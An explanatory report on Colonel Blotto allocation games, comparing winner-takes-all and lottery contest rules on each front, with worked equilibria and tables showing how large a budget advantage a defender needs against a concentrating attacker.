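# Winner-takes-all and lottery contests on each front in allocation games, and the advantage a defender needs

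## What is an allocation game, and what does the rule on each front decide?

An allocation game is a mathematical model of a conflict in which two sides divide limited forces among several places at the same time. The best-known one is the Colonel Blotto game, which the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921, before it had that name. In *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (Gross and Wagner, 1950), a research memorandum for the US Air Force, a fictional colonel and "the enemy" split their forces over a set of hills, and the larger force on each hill takes it.

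Researchers have since used the game to study election campaigns, advertising and security. In the security version, one side guards many targets and the other picks which to attack, so a practical question is how much stronger the defender must be than the attacker. For example, a defender who spreads guards across a hundred doors can outnumber the burglars five to one and still have fewer guards than burglars at the door they pick.

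How much that hurts the defender, and so how large an overall advantage the defender needs, depends on how the fight at each door is decided. If the bigger group always wins, a slight majority is enough to take the door, so the burglars should mass their people to get one. If the bigger group only has better odds, a slight majority is hardly better than a slight minority, and massing helps the burglars much less.

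Allocation games can apply to AI because the budgets may be computing power, which the defender uses to run AI systems that share human aims and the attacker uses to run systems that do not. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives an ordinary cybersecurity example in which a defender and an attacker each divide their computing power among a collection of websites.

### Budgets and fronts

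The game has n fronts, which most of the literature calls battlefields. The defender has a force budget D, and the attacker has a force budget A. Each side's plan assigns a nonnegative amount of force to each front, with a total no greater than its budget. Force is finely divisible, like money or processor time. Both sides commit to their plans simultaneously, knowing each other's budget but not each other's plan.

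Players cannot move their forces after allocating them, and a game's solution can depend on this assumption. *A Colonel Blotto Gladiator Game* (Rinott, Scarsini and Yu, 2012) studies a related game in which two coaches divide strength among gladiators who then fight one after another. The paper solves this game but notes that the solution fails if the coaches can shift strength between gladiators during the fighting.

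In this version of the game, unused force is worth nothing. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, a survey by Kovenock and Roberson (2010), calls such budgets "use-it-or-lose-it". A side therefore has no reason to save force, and the only drawback of sending a unit to one front is that it can't be used on the others. In some other versions, unused force keeps its value, so a side with enough of it may hold some back.

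The defender advantage, written R, is the defender's budget divided by the attacker's, D / A. The example used throughout has 100 fronts of equal worth, an attacker with 100 units and a defender with 500, so R = 5. If both sides spread their units evenly, the attacker has 1 unit per front and the defender has 5. The attacker can also concentrate, which means putting units on some fronts and none on the rest. An attacker who concentrates completely puts all 100 units on one front, which is 20 times the defender's average per front.

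### The rule that decides a front

Suppose one side puts x units on a front and the other puts y. A contest success function is a rule that turns these two numbers into each side's chance of winning the front. In *Approximate Equilibria in Generalized Colonel Blotto and Generalized Lottery Blotto Games*, Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019) set only two conditions for such a function. The two chances must add up to 1, and adding force must never lower a side's own chance or raise its opponent's. Many rules meet these conditions, but two dominate the literature.

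Under the auction rule, the larger force wins for certain. The chance of the side with x units is

p(x, y) = 1 if x > y, 1/2 if x = y, and 0 if x < y.

The name comes from an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. Similarly, both sides use up the forces they send to a front, whoever wins it. Authors treat ties differently. Gross and Wagner gave a tied front to nobody, while Paarporn and Marden award ties to one named player. This report follows the common convention of splitting ties evenly.

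Under the lottery rule, a side's chance equals its share of all the force on the front:

p(x, y) = x / (x + y).

Each unit works like a ticket in a draw. If both sides send nothing, each has a chance of one half.

Both rules belong, one of them as a limiting case, to a single family:

p(x, y) = x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r is the steepness, and r = 1 gives the lottery rule. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by x^r gives 1 / (1 + (y/x)^r). When y is smaller than x, the ratio y/x is below 1, so (y/x)^r approaches zero as r grows and the chance approaches 1. Vu and colleagues note that the family converges in this way to the winner-takes-all rule.

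On a front with 6 units against 4, the larger force has a chance of 1 of winning under the auction rule and 6/10, or 0.6, under the lottery rule. With r = 2, its chance is 36 / (36 + 16), about 0.69. The table adds a steeper case and two other match-ups, and each entry is the chance that the first-named force wins.

| Rule | 6 against 4 | 5.1 against 5 | 1 against 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery rule (r = 1) | 0.60 | 0.505 | 0.17 |
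| r = 2 | 0.69 | 0.510 | 0.04 |
| r = 10 | 0.98 | 0.549 | about 1 in 10 million |
| Auction rule | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle column, a 2% lead leaves the fight close to even at r = 10, although the larger force almost always wins at that r when the forces are 6 and 4. For any finite r, a small enough lead has this effect. Only under the auction rule can a tiny amount of extra force turn a certain loss into a certain win.

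Kovenock and Roberson connect the choice of rule to noise. The auction rule suits fights where luck plays little part, or where the model already includes everything that matters to the result. The lottery rule leaves a lot to chance even after both sides have committed their forces. This softens the competition, because committing slightly more than a rival no longer brings a large reward.

Every rule in the family rests on the substantive assumption that only the ratio of the two forces matters, so 6 against 4 gives the same chances of winning as 600 against 400. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derives ratio rules from a set of basic axioms and, from a different set, derives rules that depend on the difference between the forces. Under a difference rule, 6 against 4 gives the same chances as 102 against 100.

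The value p can mean either a side's chance of winning the whole front or the fraction of the front it receives, as when two firms share a market in proportion to their advertising. If a side cares only about its average total, both readings give the same numbers. They differ when a side needs the whole front, because securing 60% of a server, for example, has little value. From here on, p means the chance of winning the whole front.

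The outcome depends heavily on the rule. In the running example, suppose the defender puts 5 units on each of the 100 fronts, and the attacker chooses among three attacks that each use 100 units.

| Attack | Fronts taken, auction rule | Fronts taken on average, lottery rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit on every front | 0 | 16.7 |
| About 5.26 units on each of 19 fronts | 19 | 9.7 |
| All 100 units on one front | 1 | 0.95 |

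Under the auction rule, the even attack achieves nothing and the attack on 19 fronts is the best available, because adding a twentieth front would leave the attacker with 5 units on each and produce only ties. Under the lottery rule, with the same budgets and defence, the even attack does better than the attack on 19 fronts, because a single unit facing 5 still has a one-in-six chance of winning. This comparison doesn't solve the game, since a defender who expected the attack on 19 fronts would not keep 5 units on every front.

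### What each side wants

The count objective is one way to score the game. Each side tries to win as many fronts as possible, or the most total value if fronts differ in value. A defender who loses one of a hundred equally valuable fronts loses one hundredth of the total. The original game uses this objective, which suits cases where losing one front doesn't affect the others, such as competition over sales territories.

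Under the all-must-hold objective, the defender succeeds only by holding every front, while the attacker needs to win just one. The fronts have no separate values, because the system as a whole is either secure or breached. Paarporn and Marden give the example of a computer network, where a single exploitable weakness can expose the entire system. The defender's goal is called a weakest-link objective, and the attacker's a best-shot objective. There are also intermediate objectives, such as winning a majority of the fronts.

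The third attack in the table above can take at most one of the defender's hundred fronts. This matters little under the count objective, but under the all-must-hold objective losing one front means losing the game. The breach is certain under the auction rule and about 95% likely (100 / 105) under the lottery rule.

Small risks on each front matter more when the defender must hold every front. With a 0.99 chance of holding each of 100 fronts, a defender holds 99 on average, which is excellent by the count objective, but the chance of holding all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. This calculation assumes that outcomes on different fronts are independent, as Kovenock and Roberson assume in their survey. If the fronts tend to be held or lost together, the chance of holding all of them is higher.

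### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and value

Under the auction rule, an opponent who guesses a fixed plan can beat it. Suppose two sides have 6 units each and fight over three fronts. A side that always plays 2, 2, 2 loses two fronts to 3, 3, 0, and one that always plays 3, 3, 0 loses two fronts to 0, 4, 2. The opponent can beat any fixed plan this way, by abandoning the front where the plan is strongest and using the force saved there to outbid it on the other two.

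A side can avoid being predictable by using a mixed strategy, which means drawing its allocation at random from a distribution planned in advance. An opponent who knows the distribution still cannot predict the draw. In the Blotto game, every possible allocation must fit within the budget. The amounts on different fronts therefore cannot be independent, because a high draw on one front leaves less for the rest. Much of the technical difficulty of the subject comes from this constraint.

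An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side can do better on average by changing only its own strategy. Each strategy may be mixed or a single fixed plan.

The game is also constant-sum, meaning that the two sides' results always add up to the same total. With 100 equal fronts and the count objective, every front that the defender loses is one that the attacker gains, and the total is 100. With the all-must-hold objective, the defender's chance of success and the attacker's add up to 1. In such a game each side can ask what result it could guarantee against the worst possible opponent. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, describes that worst case as one where the opponent has somehow found out which strategy you chose. For the defender the guaranteed result is

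V = the maximum, over the defender's mixed strategies, of the minimum, over the attacker's strategies, of the defender's average result.

Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that this number equals the lowest average result to which the attacker can hold the defender. This shared number is the value of the game, and every equilibrium yields it. In the three-front example, no fixed plan guarantees more than one front, as the recipe above shows. The value is 1.5 fronts, because the sides are identical and their guarantees must add up to three, so randomising raises the defender's guarantee by half a front.

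Von Neumann proved his theorem for games with finitely many plans, but a Blotto game has a continuum of them, and under the auction rule its payoffs jump at ties. In *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, Bichler and Ghosh (2026) observe that general theorems used in some earlier papers can fail to apply here, and they prove directly that the two guarantees coincide. They also give the first efficient method for computing approximate equilibria under the auction rule for any pair of budgets and any front values, provided both sides agree on the value of each front. Rounding all forces to a grid is unreliable. In one of their examples, with two fronts, a player who steps off the grid gains a twelfth of the total value against an equilibrium of the rounded game, and there are arbitrarily fine grids with the same defect.

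The economist Brian Roberson solved the auction-rule game for fronts of equal worth in 2006. His solution requires randomising unless one side is overwhelmingly stronger, whereas Friedman's 1958 solution under the lottery rule requires none.

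## How is the game played when the larger force always wins?

Under the auction rule, every fixed plan has a weak point. Suppose the defender divides a total force D among n equal fronts, and the attacker learns exactly how much is on each. The average is D/n, so at least one front has D/n or less. An attacker with more than D/n in total can take that front by sending slightly more than D/n to it. Rearranging the defence doesn't help, because adding force to some fronts leaves less for the others.

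The attacker can usually take many fronts by outbidding the defender on the weakest ones until its own force runs out. In the running example, the 19 weakest fronts hold at most 19 × 5 = 95 of the defender's 500 units, however the defender divides them. The attacker has 100 units, so it can take all 19. An even spread loses exactly 19 fronts, so it is the defender's best fixed plan.

A fixed attack does even worse. A defender who knows where the attacker's 100 units are can match them on every front, then use the remaining 400 to add a little more everywhere and hold every front. Since the attacker can always take something from a fixed defence, no pair of fixed plans can be an equilibrium. For this to hold, according to the survey by Kovenock and Roberson, the attacker's budget must be more than 1/n of the defender's and no larger than the defender's.

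Both sides therefore have to randomise. Borel worked out how to do so for three fronts and equal budgets. In 1950, Gross and Wagner extended his solution to any number of equal fronts with equal budgets, and to two fronts with unequal budgets. According to Paarporn and Marden, the two-front solution remained the state of the art for over fifty years.

### Roberson's solution for equal fronts

Roberson's 2006 solution covers unequal budgets and three or more equal fronts. When A/D is above 2/n, the equilibrium looks like this on any single front:

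- The defender, as the stronger side, draws its force uniformly from the range 0 to 2D/n, so every amount in that range is equally likely.
- The attacker puts nothing on the front with probability 1 − A/D. Otherwise it draws from the same range, also uniformly.

The defender's average on each front is the middle of the range, D/n, so its average total is D. The attacker's average on each front is A/D times as large, or A/n, so its average total is A.

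To check the defender's half, consider an attacker who puts y units on a front, with y no greater than 2D/n. It wins if the defender's draw is below y, which has probability y / (2D/n) = ny / (2D). Adding this up over all the fronts gives

fronts taken = (n / 2D) × (total force sent) ≤ nA / (2D).

Units above 2D/n on one front are wasted, so no attack can do better than this.

For the attacker's half, consider a defender who puts x units on a front, with x above zero and no greater than 2D/n. It holds the front if the attacker stays away, and also if the attacker comes with less than x. The chance is

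(1 − A/D) + (A/D) × nx / (2D).

The amounts x add up to at most D, so the defender's total over n fronts is at most n(1 − A/D) + nA/(2D), which simplifies to n(1 − A/(2D)). The two limits add up to exactly n. Neither side can improve on its own strategy, and the defender's share of the fronts is

1 − A/(2D) = 1 − 1/(2R).

In the running example, the range is 0 to 10 units, and the defender draws 5 units per front on average. The attacker leaves each front empty with probability 0.8, so it strikes about 20 of the 100 fronts, also with an average of 5 units each. Although its budget is only a fifth of the defender's, the attacker wins half the fronts it strikes, or 10 on average. The defender holds the other 90, whereas it would lose 19 fronts without randomising.

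By the same calculation, an extra unit of force is worth n/(2D), or 0.1 of a front, to the attacker. It is worth only 0.02 of a front to the defender, because four fifths of the defender's force sits on fronts that nobody attacks.

### Why the attacker leaves fronts empty

Against this defence, the attacker does not win more fronts on average by concentrating its units. Each unit adds 0.1 to the expected number of fronts won, as long as no front gets more than 10 units. The attacker wins 10 fronts on average if it puts one unit on every front, with a 0.1 probability of winning each, and exactly 10 if it puts ten units on each of ten fronts.

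The attacker has to concentrate its forces because of how the defender could respond. The last column of the table is for a defender that knows the attacker's method, but not which fronts it will pick, and chooses the best response.

| Attack with 100 units | Fronts taken from Roberson's defence | Fronts taken from a defender who knows the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit on every front | 10 | 0 |
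| 5 units on each of 20 random fronts | 10 | about 0.2 |
| 10 units on each of 10 random fronts | 10 | about 5.1 |
| 100 units on one random front | 1 | about 0.96 |
| Roberson's mixture | 10 | 10 |

If the attacker spreads its 100 units evenly, a defender who expects this can stop it everywhere with slightly more than 1 unit per front. Sending 5 units to each of 20 randomly chosen fronts is hardly better, because the defender can put slightly more than 5 on 99 of the 100 fronts. The attacker therefore has to hide how much it sends as well as where. To leave the defender with no especially good amount to place on a front, the attacker must make every amount from 0 to 10 equally likely on each front it attacks. It then sends an average of 5 units to each of those fronts, so its 100 units cover only 20 fronts and it must leave the other 80 empty.

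Kovenock and Roberson's survey calls the weaker side's strategy "guerrilla warfare". It calls the stronger side's strategy "stochastic complete coverage" because that side puts some force on every front. When A/D is above 2/n, each side's distribution of force on a single front is unique, so the weaker side abandons fronts at random in every equilibrium.

### Making every draw fit the budget

So far the two strategies meet their budgets only on average. If the defender drew its force on each of the 100 fronts independently, the total would exceed 500 units about half the time, and would exceed it by 20 units or more about a quarter of the time. The draws therefore have to be linked. As Bichler and Ghosh point out, they must total exactly 500 every time, because a total that never exceeded 500 but sometimes fell below it would average less than 500.

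In the running example, the defender can do this easily by sorting its fronts into 50 pairs. For each pair it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 10, and puts u units on one front and 10 − u on the other. Each front then has the right distribution, and the total is always 500. The attacker can pick 20 fronts at random, pair them up and do the same, which always uses 100 units.

Linking the fronts hurts neither side under the count objective. Each front counts separately, so the average result depends only on the distribution of forces on each front, not on how forces on different fronts are correlated. Even an attacker who knew the defender's pairs couldn't exploit them, because both sides commit their forces simultaneously.

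Pairing doesn't always work, because the number of fronts may be odd, the attacker's budget may require striking 20.6 fronts on average, or the fronts may differ in value. Much of Roberson's proof shows that a suitable link still exists in these cases. Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, recognised the task as a known problem in probability called joint mixability, the question of whether several random numbers with given distributions can be linked so that their sum never varies.

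Their method first chooses which fronts to leave empty, without changing any front's overall chance of being empty. It then sorts the remaining fronts into at most three groups, draws one number per group, and divides it among the group's fronts in proportion to their ranges. At most one front is left over, so at most four numbers have to add up to the budget. Perchet and colleagues linked these numbers approximately. Bichler and Ghosh found exact formulas for linking them, and a computer can now draw a full allocation in time proportional to the number of fronts.

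### The expected-budget version

The linking problem can also be avoided by requiring each side to meet its budget only on average. In this version, the General Lotto game, a side may overspend on one draw if it underspends on others, so it can draw its force for each front independently. *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games* (Hart, 2008) introduced the game under that name for forces that come in whole units, and used its solution to solve some cases of the original game. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) solved it for divisible forces, any two budgets and any front values.

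When both sides agree on what each front is worth, the weaker side's share is A/(2D), regardless of the number of fronts or their relative worth. This simplicity has made the game a common starting point for harder models. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), for example, uses it to study a side that can strike only one front at a time and therefore wins less.

The expected-budget version suits a conflict that recurs, where a side can save on one occasion and spend more on another. It fits badly where each side has a fixed stock of force and a single chance to use it. The two versions give the same shares whenever A/D is at least 2/n, which covers most budgets, and different shares below that.

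### Attackers with less than 2/n of the defender's budget

Roberson's solution sometimes requires the attacker to send nearly 2D/n units to one front. In the running example 2D/n is 10, so an attacker with only 8 units can't do this even by sending all of them to one front.

*Errata* (Roberson, 2010), a correction to the 2006 article, gives the solution for A/D between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n. The attacker leaves each front empty with probability 1 − 2/n and otherwise draws an amount uniformly between 0 and its whole budget. It can do this by picking two fronts at random and dividing its budget between them at a uniformly random point. The defender puts exactly A units on some fronts, matching the attacker's whole budget, and draws uniformly between 0 and A on the rest. Against an attacker with 8 units, each front has a one-in-four chance of getting the full 8 from the defender. The attacker wins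 2(1 − R/n) fronts on average.

The table keeps the defender at 500 units on 100 fronts and shrinks the attacker.

| Attacker's units | R | Fronts taken, fixed budgets | Fronts taken, expected-budget version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 62.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Just under 5 | Just over 100 | 0 | 0.50 |

When R = n, the defender can match the attacker's entire force on every front, so it no longer needs to randomise and the attacker cannot win any front. The attacker could still tie on one, so the defender needs either slightly more force or a rule that gives it the ties. Holding 90 of the 100 fronts on average takes five times the attacker's budget, but holding all of them for certain takes a hundred times, and holding all of a thousand fronts would take a thousand times.

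Just short of that point, the attacker still has a small chance of winning a front. If its budget is even slightly above D/n, the defender can't match it on all n fronts, so at least one is exposed. An attacker who puts everything on a random front therefore has at least a 1/n chance of winning it. For R between n − 1 and n, the attacker wins on average at least 1/n of a front and at most 2/n, the value Roberson's formula gives at R = n − 1.

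The expected-budget version has no such threshold. An attacker who averages just under 5 units can send nothing about half the time and nearly 10 units to a single front the other half, and still take about half a front on average. This version is therefore misleading for a defender who wants to be sure of holding every front against an attacker with a fixed budget.

### Fronts of unequal worth

If fronts differ in value, the natural solution scales each front's range to its share of the total value. A front with share v gets a range from 0 to 2vD, and the chances stay as before. The attacker must have enough force to reach the top of any single range, so 2vD can't exceed A, and no front's share may exceed A/(2D). Perchet and colleagues proved that the single-front distributions can be linked if and only if this condition holds. At R = 5, no front may be worth more than a tenth of the total.

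This was a large advance. Researchers had already solved the game for equal budgets and for two fronts. For unequal budgets and more than two fronts, the known solutions generally required each front to have the same value as at least two others.

Suppose instead that one front in the running example carries a fifth of the total value. The range for that front would run to 200 units, but the attacker has only 100. The defender can still carry out its side of the solution, because it has enough units to send 200 to one front and can link its draws as long as no front is worth more than half the total. So it can still keep the attacker to a tenth of the value. The attacker can't carry out its own side, so the formula no longer guarantees it that tenth.

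Perchet and colleagues left these lopsided games open. Bichler and Ghosh's approximation method covers them but doesn't supply a formula. Because it can't rely on a grid of force levels, it uses the fact that rounding a good strategy down to a few of its own percentiles barely changes the chance of winning any front, so a short list of amounts per front is enough. The method then checks replies that tie with those amounts or just exceed them, which covers everything an opponent could gain by deviating.

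All of this assumes that the two sides value the fronts alike. If they don't, the game is no longer constant-sum and may not have a single value. Kovenock and Roberson's 2015 paper gives an expected-budget example in which the sides have equal budgets but their valuations of most fronts differ by a factor of nine. The example has five equilibria, across which one side's share of the total value it places on the fronts ranges from 54% to 93%.

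### Forces that come in whole units

Guards and patrol cars come in whole units, which makes ties common and means that remainders matter. Hart solved the game with equal fronts when the budgets are equal or close together. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (Dziubiński, 2025) solved most of the remaining cases by building strategies for many fronts out of small blocks of two to five fronts, much like the pairs above.

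The running example is one of the solved cases, and its value is the same as with divisible force, with the defender holding 90 fronts. This depends on 500 dividing evenly by 100 and on both numbers being even. A defender with 550 units can't put 5.5 on each front. By Dziubiński's formula, an attacker with 100 units then takes about 9.17 fronts, compared with 9.09 if force were divisible.

Nobody has a formula for some of these games, mainly those where the attacker is only slightly stronger than the defender's average on one front. The divisible game was awkward in the same region. If the defender has 500 units on 100 fronts, the games without a formula are those where the attacker has 6 or 7 units. A few games with three fronts also lack one. Since 2019, computer scientists have had methods for solving any particular two-sided game of this kind, in a time that grows moderately with the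 number of units and fronts.

With more players, equilibria become hard to compute. Bichler and Ghosh's *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values* (2026) showed that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in whole-unit games among many players who value the fronts differently. No fast general method is known for problems in this class. The result holds even when each player has only three units. A month later, *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (2026) showed that the problem remains hard with only five players, at a stricter standard of accuracy.

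## How is the game played when winning chances rise smoothly with spending?

Under the lottery rule, each side has a single best plan and no reason to hide it. Friedman (1958), in *Game-Theory Models in the Allocation of Advertising Expenditures*, reached this result by studying how a company should divide its advertising budget among sales areas and media when a rival is doing the same.

In Friedman's solution, each side divides its budget among the fronts in proportion to their values. A front with a tenth of the total value gets a tenth of the defender's force and a tenth of the attacker's. The ratio between the two forces is then the same everywhere, so each side wins a share of the total value equal to its share of the total force. For the defender, that share is

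D / (D + A) = R / (R + 1).

In the running example, the defender puts 5 units on each front and the attacker puts 1. On average, the defender holds five sixths of the fronts, or 83.3, and the attacker takes the other 16.7. With the same budgets under the auction rule, the attacker takes 10.

### Why proportional allocation is an equilibrium

Consider a front of value v, with d units from the defender and a units from the attacker. On average the defender gets v·d / (d + a) from it. The marginal return is the rate at which this amount grows as the defender adds force, which is the derivative with respect to d:

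v·a / (d + a)².

The first step is to show that proportional allocations make this number equal on every front. Let V be the total value of all fronts, so that d = Dv/V and a = Av/V. The top of the fraction becomes Av²/V and the bottom becomes (D + A)²v²/V². The v² cancels, which leaves

AV / (D + A)².

This expression is the same on every front, so the defender gains nothing by moving a tiny amount of force from one front to another.

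The second step rules out gains from larger shifts of force. The marginal return on a front falls as d grows, because d appears only in its denominator. If the defender keeps shifting force from one front to another, each further unit gains less on the second front and loses more on the first. Any departure from the proportional allocation therefore makes the defender worse off.

Diminishing returns also make randomising pointless. A defender who puts 5 units on a front against an attacker's 1 unit holds it with probability 0.833. If the defender instead tosses a coin to choose between 4 and 6 units, the average probability falls to 0.829.

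The same two steps apply to the attacker, whose marginal return is v·d / (d + a)². Each plan is the only best reply to the other, so the pair is an equilibrium. It is the only equilibrium because, in a constant-sum game, any equilibrium plan must be a best reply to every equilibrium plan of the opponent, and only the proportional plan is a best reply to the proportional plan.

### What concentration costs the attacker

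The table shows how the attacker in the running example does when it splits its 100 units evenly among a chosen number of fronts and the defender has 5 units on every front.

| Fronts attacked | Units on each | Chance of winning each | Fronts taken on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.29 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.17 | 16.7 |

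The first unit on a front raises the attacker's chance of winning there from zero to one in six. The tenth unit adds about 0.024, and the hundredth adds less than 0.0005. An attacker who masses its force gives up first units on other fronts to add later units that do much less. Concentrating on ten fronts instead of a hundred reduces its winnings by 60%, whereas the same change did not reduce them against the defender's equilibrium strategy under the auction rule.

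A player loses much less by dividing resources moderately unevenly, which may help explain how people play the game. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games*, Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2011) had 128 students play under both the winner-takes-all and lottery rules. One player in each pair divided 200 tokens among eight boxes, and the other divided 120. Under the lottery rule, theory predicts that the stronger player will put 25 tokens in each box and the weaker player 15.

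Under the lottery rule, the students' allocations centred on the predicted numbers, 25 per box for the stronger players and 15 for the weaker ones. But the stronger players chose exactly 25 less than half the time, and the weaker ones chose exactly 15 only about a third of the time. Neither figure changed much with practice. The stronger players won 64% of the boxes, close to the predicted 62.5%. Under the auction rule they won 71%, against a prediction of 70%.

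Players who divided their tokens less evenly earned less, but the difference could be tiny. A weaker player who put 10 tokens in four boxes and 20 in the other four, against an opponent with 25 in each, would win 2.92 boxes on average, compared with 3 from an even split. At the experiment's exchange rate, the player would lose about two cents a round. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that players made mistakes and reacted to the random draws of earlier rounds.

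### Replies to an uneven defence

The proportional plan is the best reply to a proportional opponent, but not to an uneven one. *A full characterization of best-response functions in the lottery Colonel Blotto game* (Kovenock and Arjona, 2019) gives the best reply in general. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a process like filling a basin with water. The attacker starts with the front where its marginal return is highest and adds force until the return there drops to that of the next-best front. It then adds to both, bringing in further fronts as the common return falls, until its budget runs out.

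Before the attacker sends anything, its marginal return on a front is v/d. If that is below the level at which the budget runs out, the front gets nothing. On each front that the attacker does contest, it puts

a = √(v·d) × (A + S) / T − d,

where S is the defender's total force on the contested fronts and T is the sum of √(v·d) over them.

For example, a defender might cut 90 of its 100 fronts to 4 units each and put 14 on each of the other ten. The attacker's best reply is to ignore the ten strong fronts and put about 1.11 units on each of the 90 weak ones. Its marginal return there is about 0.15 fronts per unit, whereas the first small amount of force sent against 14 units would return only 1/14, or about 0.07. The attacker then wins 19.6 fronts on average instead of 16.7.

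So under the lottery rule, the attacker can do better by concentrating some of its spending, but only if the defender has spread its units unevenly, and the imbalance must be fairly large to matter much. If the defender puts 4 units on half its fronts and 6 on the other half, the attacker's best reply takes 17.5 fronts.

### When revealing the plan costs nothing

Under the lottery rule, a defender loses nothing by revealing its allocation. An attacker who learns that the defender has put 5 units on every front can do no better than to put 1 unit on each, as it would have done anyway, so the defender still holds 83.3 fronts on average. Under the auction rule, revealing the allocation would increase the defender's losses from 10 fronts to 19.

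Whether moving first matters depends on whether the two sides agree about the relative worth of the fronts. Liu and colleagues studied a version of the game in which one side, the leader, commits to an allocation that the other side, the follower, sees before replying. They proved that moving first changes nothing if the leader's value for each front is the same multiple of the follower's. The only other case in which it changes nothing is when the fronts fall into two groups with different multiples and the budgets happen to be in one particular ratio.

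In their example of what happens otherwise, the leader values two fronts at 1 and 5, and the follower values them at 1 and 0.5. The follower has 1 unit of force. Each pair of allocations in the table gives the force on the first front, then the second.

| Leader's budget | Order of play | Leader's allocation | Follower's allocation | Leader's result | Follower's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
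| 0.5 | Simultaneous | 0.025, 0.475 | 0.340, 0.660 | 2.16 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | Leader first | 0.136, 0.364 | 0.559, 0.441 | 2.46 | 1.08 |
| 2 | Simultaneous | 0.667, 1.333 | 0.833, 0.167 | 4.89 | 0.61 |
| 2 | Leader first | 0.543, 1.457 | 0.847, 0.153 | 4.92 | 0.66 |

The leader gains by influencing how the follower responds. When the leader adds force to a front, the follower's marginal return there rises if the leader is the weaker side on that front and falls if it is the stronger. With a budget of 0.5, the leader is weaker on both fronts and can use the first, which it values less, as a decoy. Moving 0.11 units there draws 0.22 of the follower's units away from the front the leader values more.

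With a budget of 2, the leader does the opposite. It accepts a lower chance of winning the first front, which the follower prefers, and raises its chance on the second. Both sides end up better off, which could not happen if they agreed on the fronts' values, because the game would then be constant-sum.

Moving first can multiply the leader's result by at most (leader's budget + follower's budget) / leader's budget, so a defender with R = 5 could improve its result by at most a fifth. This is because, in a simultaneous equilibrium, each side already gets at least its share of the total force multiplied by the total value it places on the fronts. Liu and colleagues prove this minimum by noting that a side could copy its opponent's allocation, scaled to its own budget, and win that share of every front. The bound grows without limit as the leader's budget shrinks, and in some two-front games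 the improvement does too.

The simultaneous game also becomes more complicated when players value the fronts differently. *A lottery Blotto game with heterogeneous items of asymmetric valuations* (2018) proves that an equilibrium exists for any finite number of players, and characterises all the equilibria for two players. There can be more than one equilibrium, and nobody has found a general formula for them.

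### Gentler rules and fronts that favour one side

Friedman's proof uses the lottery rule only for its diminishing returns, so it should carry over to other rules that have them. Robson (2005), in *Multi-Item Contests*, extended the solution to every steepness r above 0 and up to 1. If all fronts have the same r, both sides still divide their budgets in proportion to value, and the defender's share becomes

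R^r / (R^r + 1).

With r = 1/2 and R = 5, this is about 0.69, so the attacker takes 31 of the 100 fronts instead of 16.7. A lower r helps the weaker side because a lead in force counts for less. When r is above 1, the first units on a front can bring rising returns, so equalizing marginal returns across fronts no longer guarantees a best reply.

Robson also allowed fronts to favour one side, by multiplying the defender's x^r on a front by a constant. The defender's force is still R times the attacker's on every front, but neither side now allocates by value alone. Robson's formula simplifies to a rule in which each side spends on a front in proportion to

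v × r × p × (1 − p),

where p is the defender's chance of holding that front in equilibrium. The product p(1 − p) is largest when the fight is even, so force goes to the fronts where the result is most in doubt.

Suppose the defender in the running example fortifies 50 of its fronts, so that each of its units there counts as four. Its chance of holding a fortified front rises from 5/6 to 20/21. Both sides then shift units to the other 50 fronts, because extra units would change little at the fortified ones. The defender puts about 2.5 units on each fortified front and 7.5 on each ordinary one, and the attacker puts about 0.5 and 1.5. The attacker takes 10.7 fronts on average.

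With such advantages, a side's share of the value need not match its share of the force. Robson notes that the richer side can even win less than the poorer one. If each attacking unit counted as ten on every front, a defender with R = 5 would hold only a third of the fronts.

In equilibrium, both sides in these games put some force on every front, but they may leave a front empty if each already has some strength there before spending anything. Suppose two sides have 100 units each to divide between two equally valuable fronts, and each starts with a built-in strength of 10 units on the first. By Robson's condition for r = 1, both sides will ignore the second front if each has a built-in strength of 110 units or more there, because an extra unit would hardly change the odds.

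### Saving force for later

If unspent force keeps its value, a side stops spending once another unit would add less on the fronts than it is worth unspent. In the running example, when both sides have spent their full budgets, an extra unit gains the attacker 0.139 of a front and the defender 0.028 (one front per 36 units).

According to a formula in Kovenock and Roberson's survey, the defender will therefore commit all 500 units only if it values each front at 36 units of force or more. If both sides value each front at 16 units, the defender commits 300 and keeps 200, while the attacker still commits all 100. Each side still divides the force it commits evenly across the fronts, and the attacker takes 25 of them. A defender with five times the attacker's force may thus choose to fight with only three times as much.

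The two sides have a different reason to save force when they fight over the fronts one after another. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (Anbarci, Cingiz and Ismail, 2022) studies a game in which everyone sees what each player spent on a front, and who won it, before moving on to the next. In one equilibrium, each player spends a fraction of its remaining budget equal to the front's share of the remaining value. In the running example, each side spends a hundredth of its budget on the first front and a ninety-ninth of what is left on the second. This again comes to 5 units against 1 on every front.

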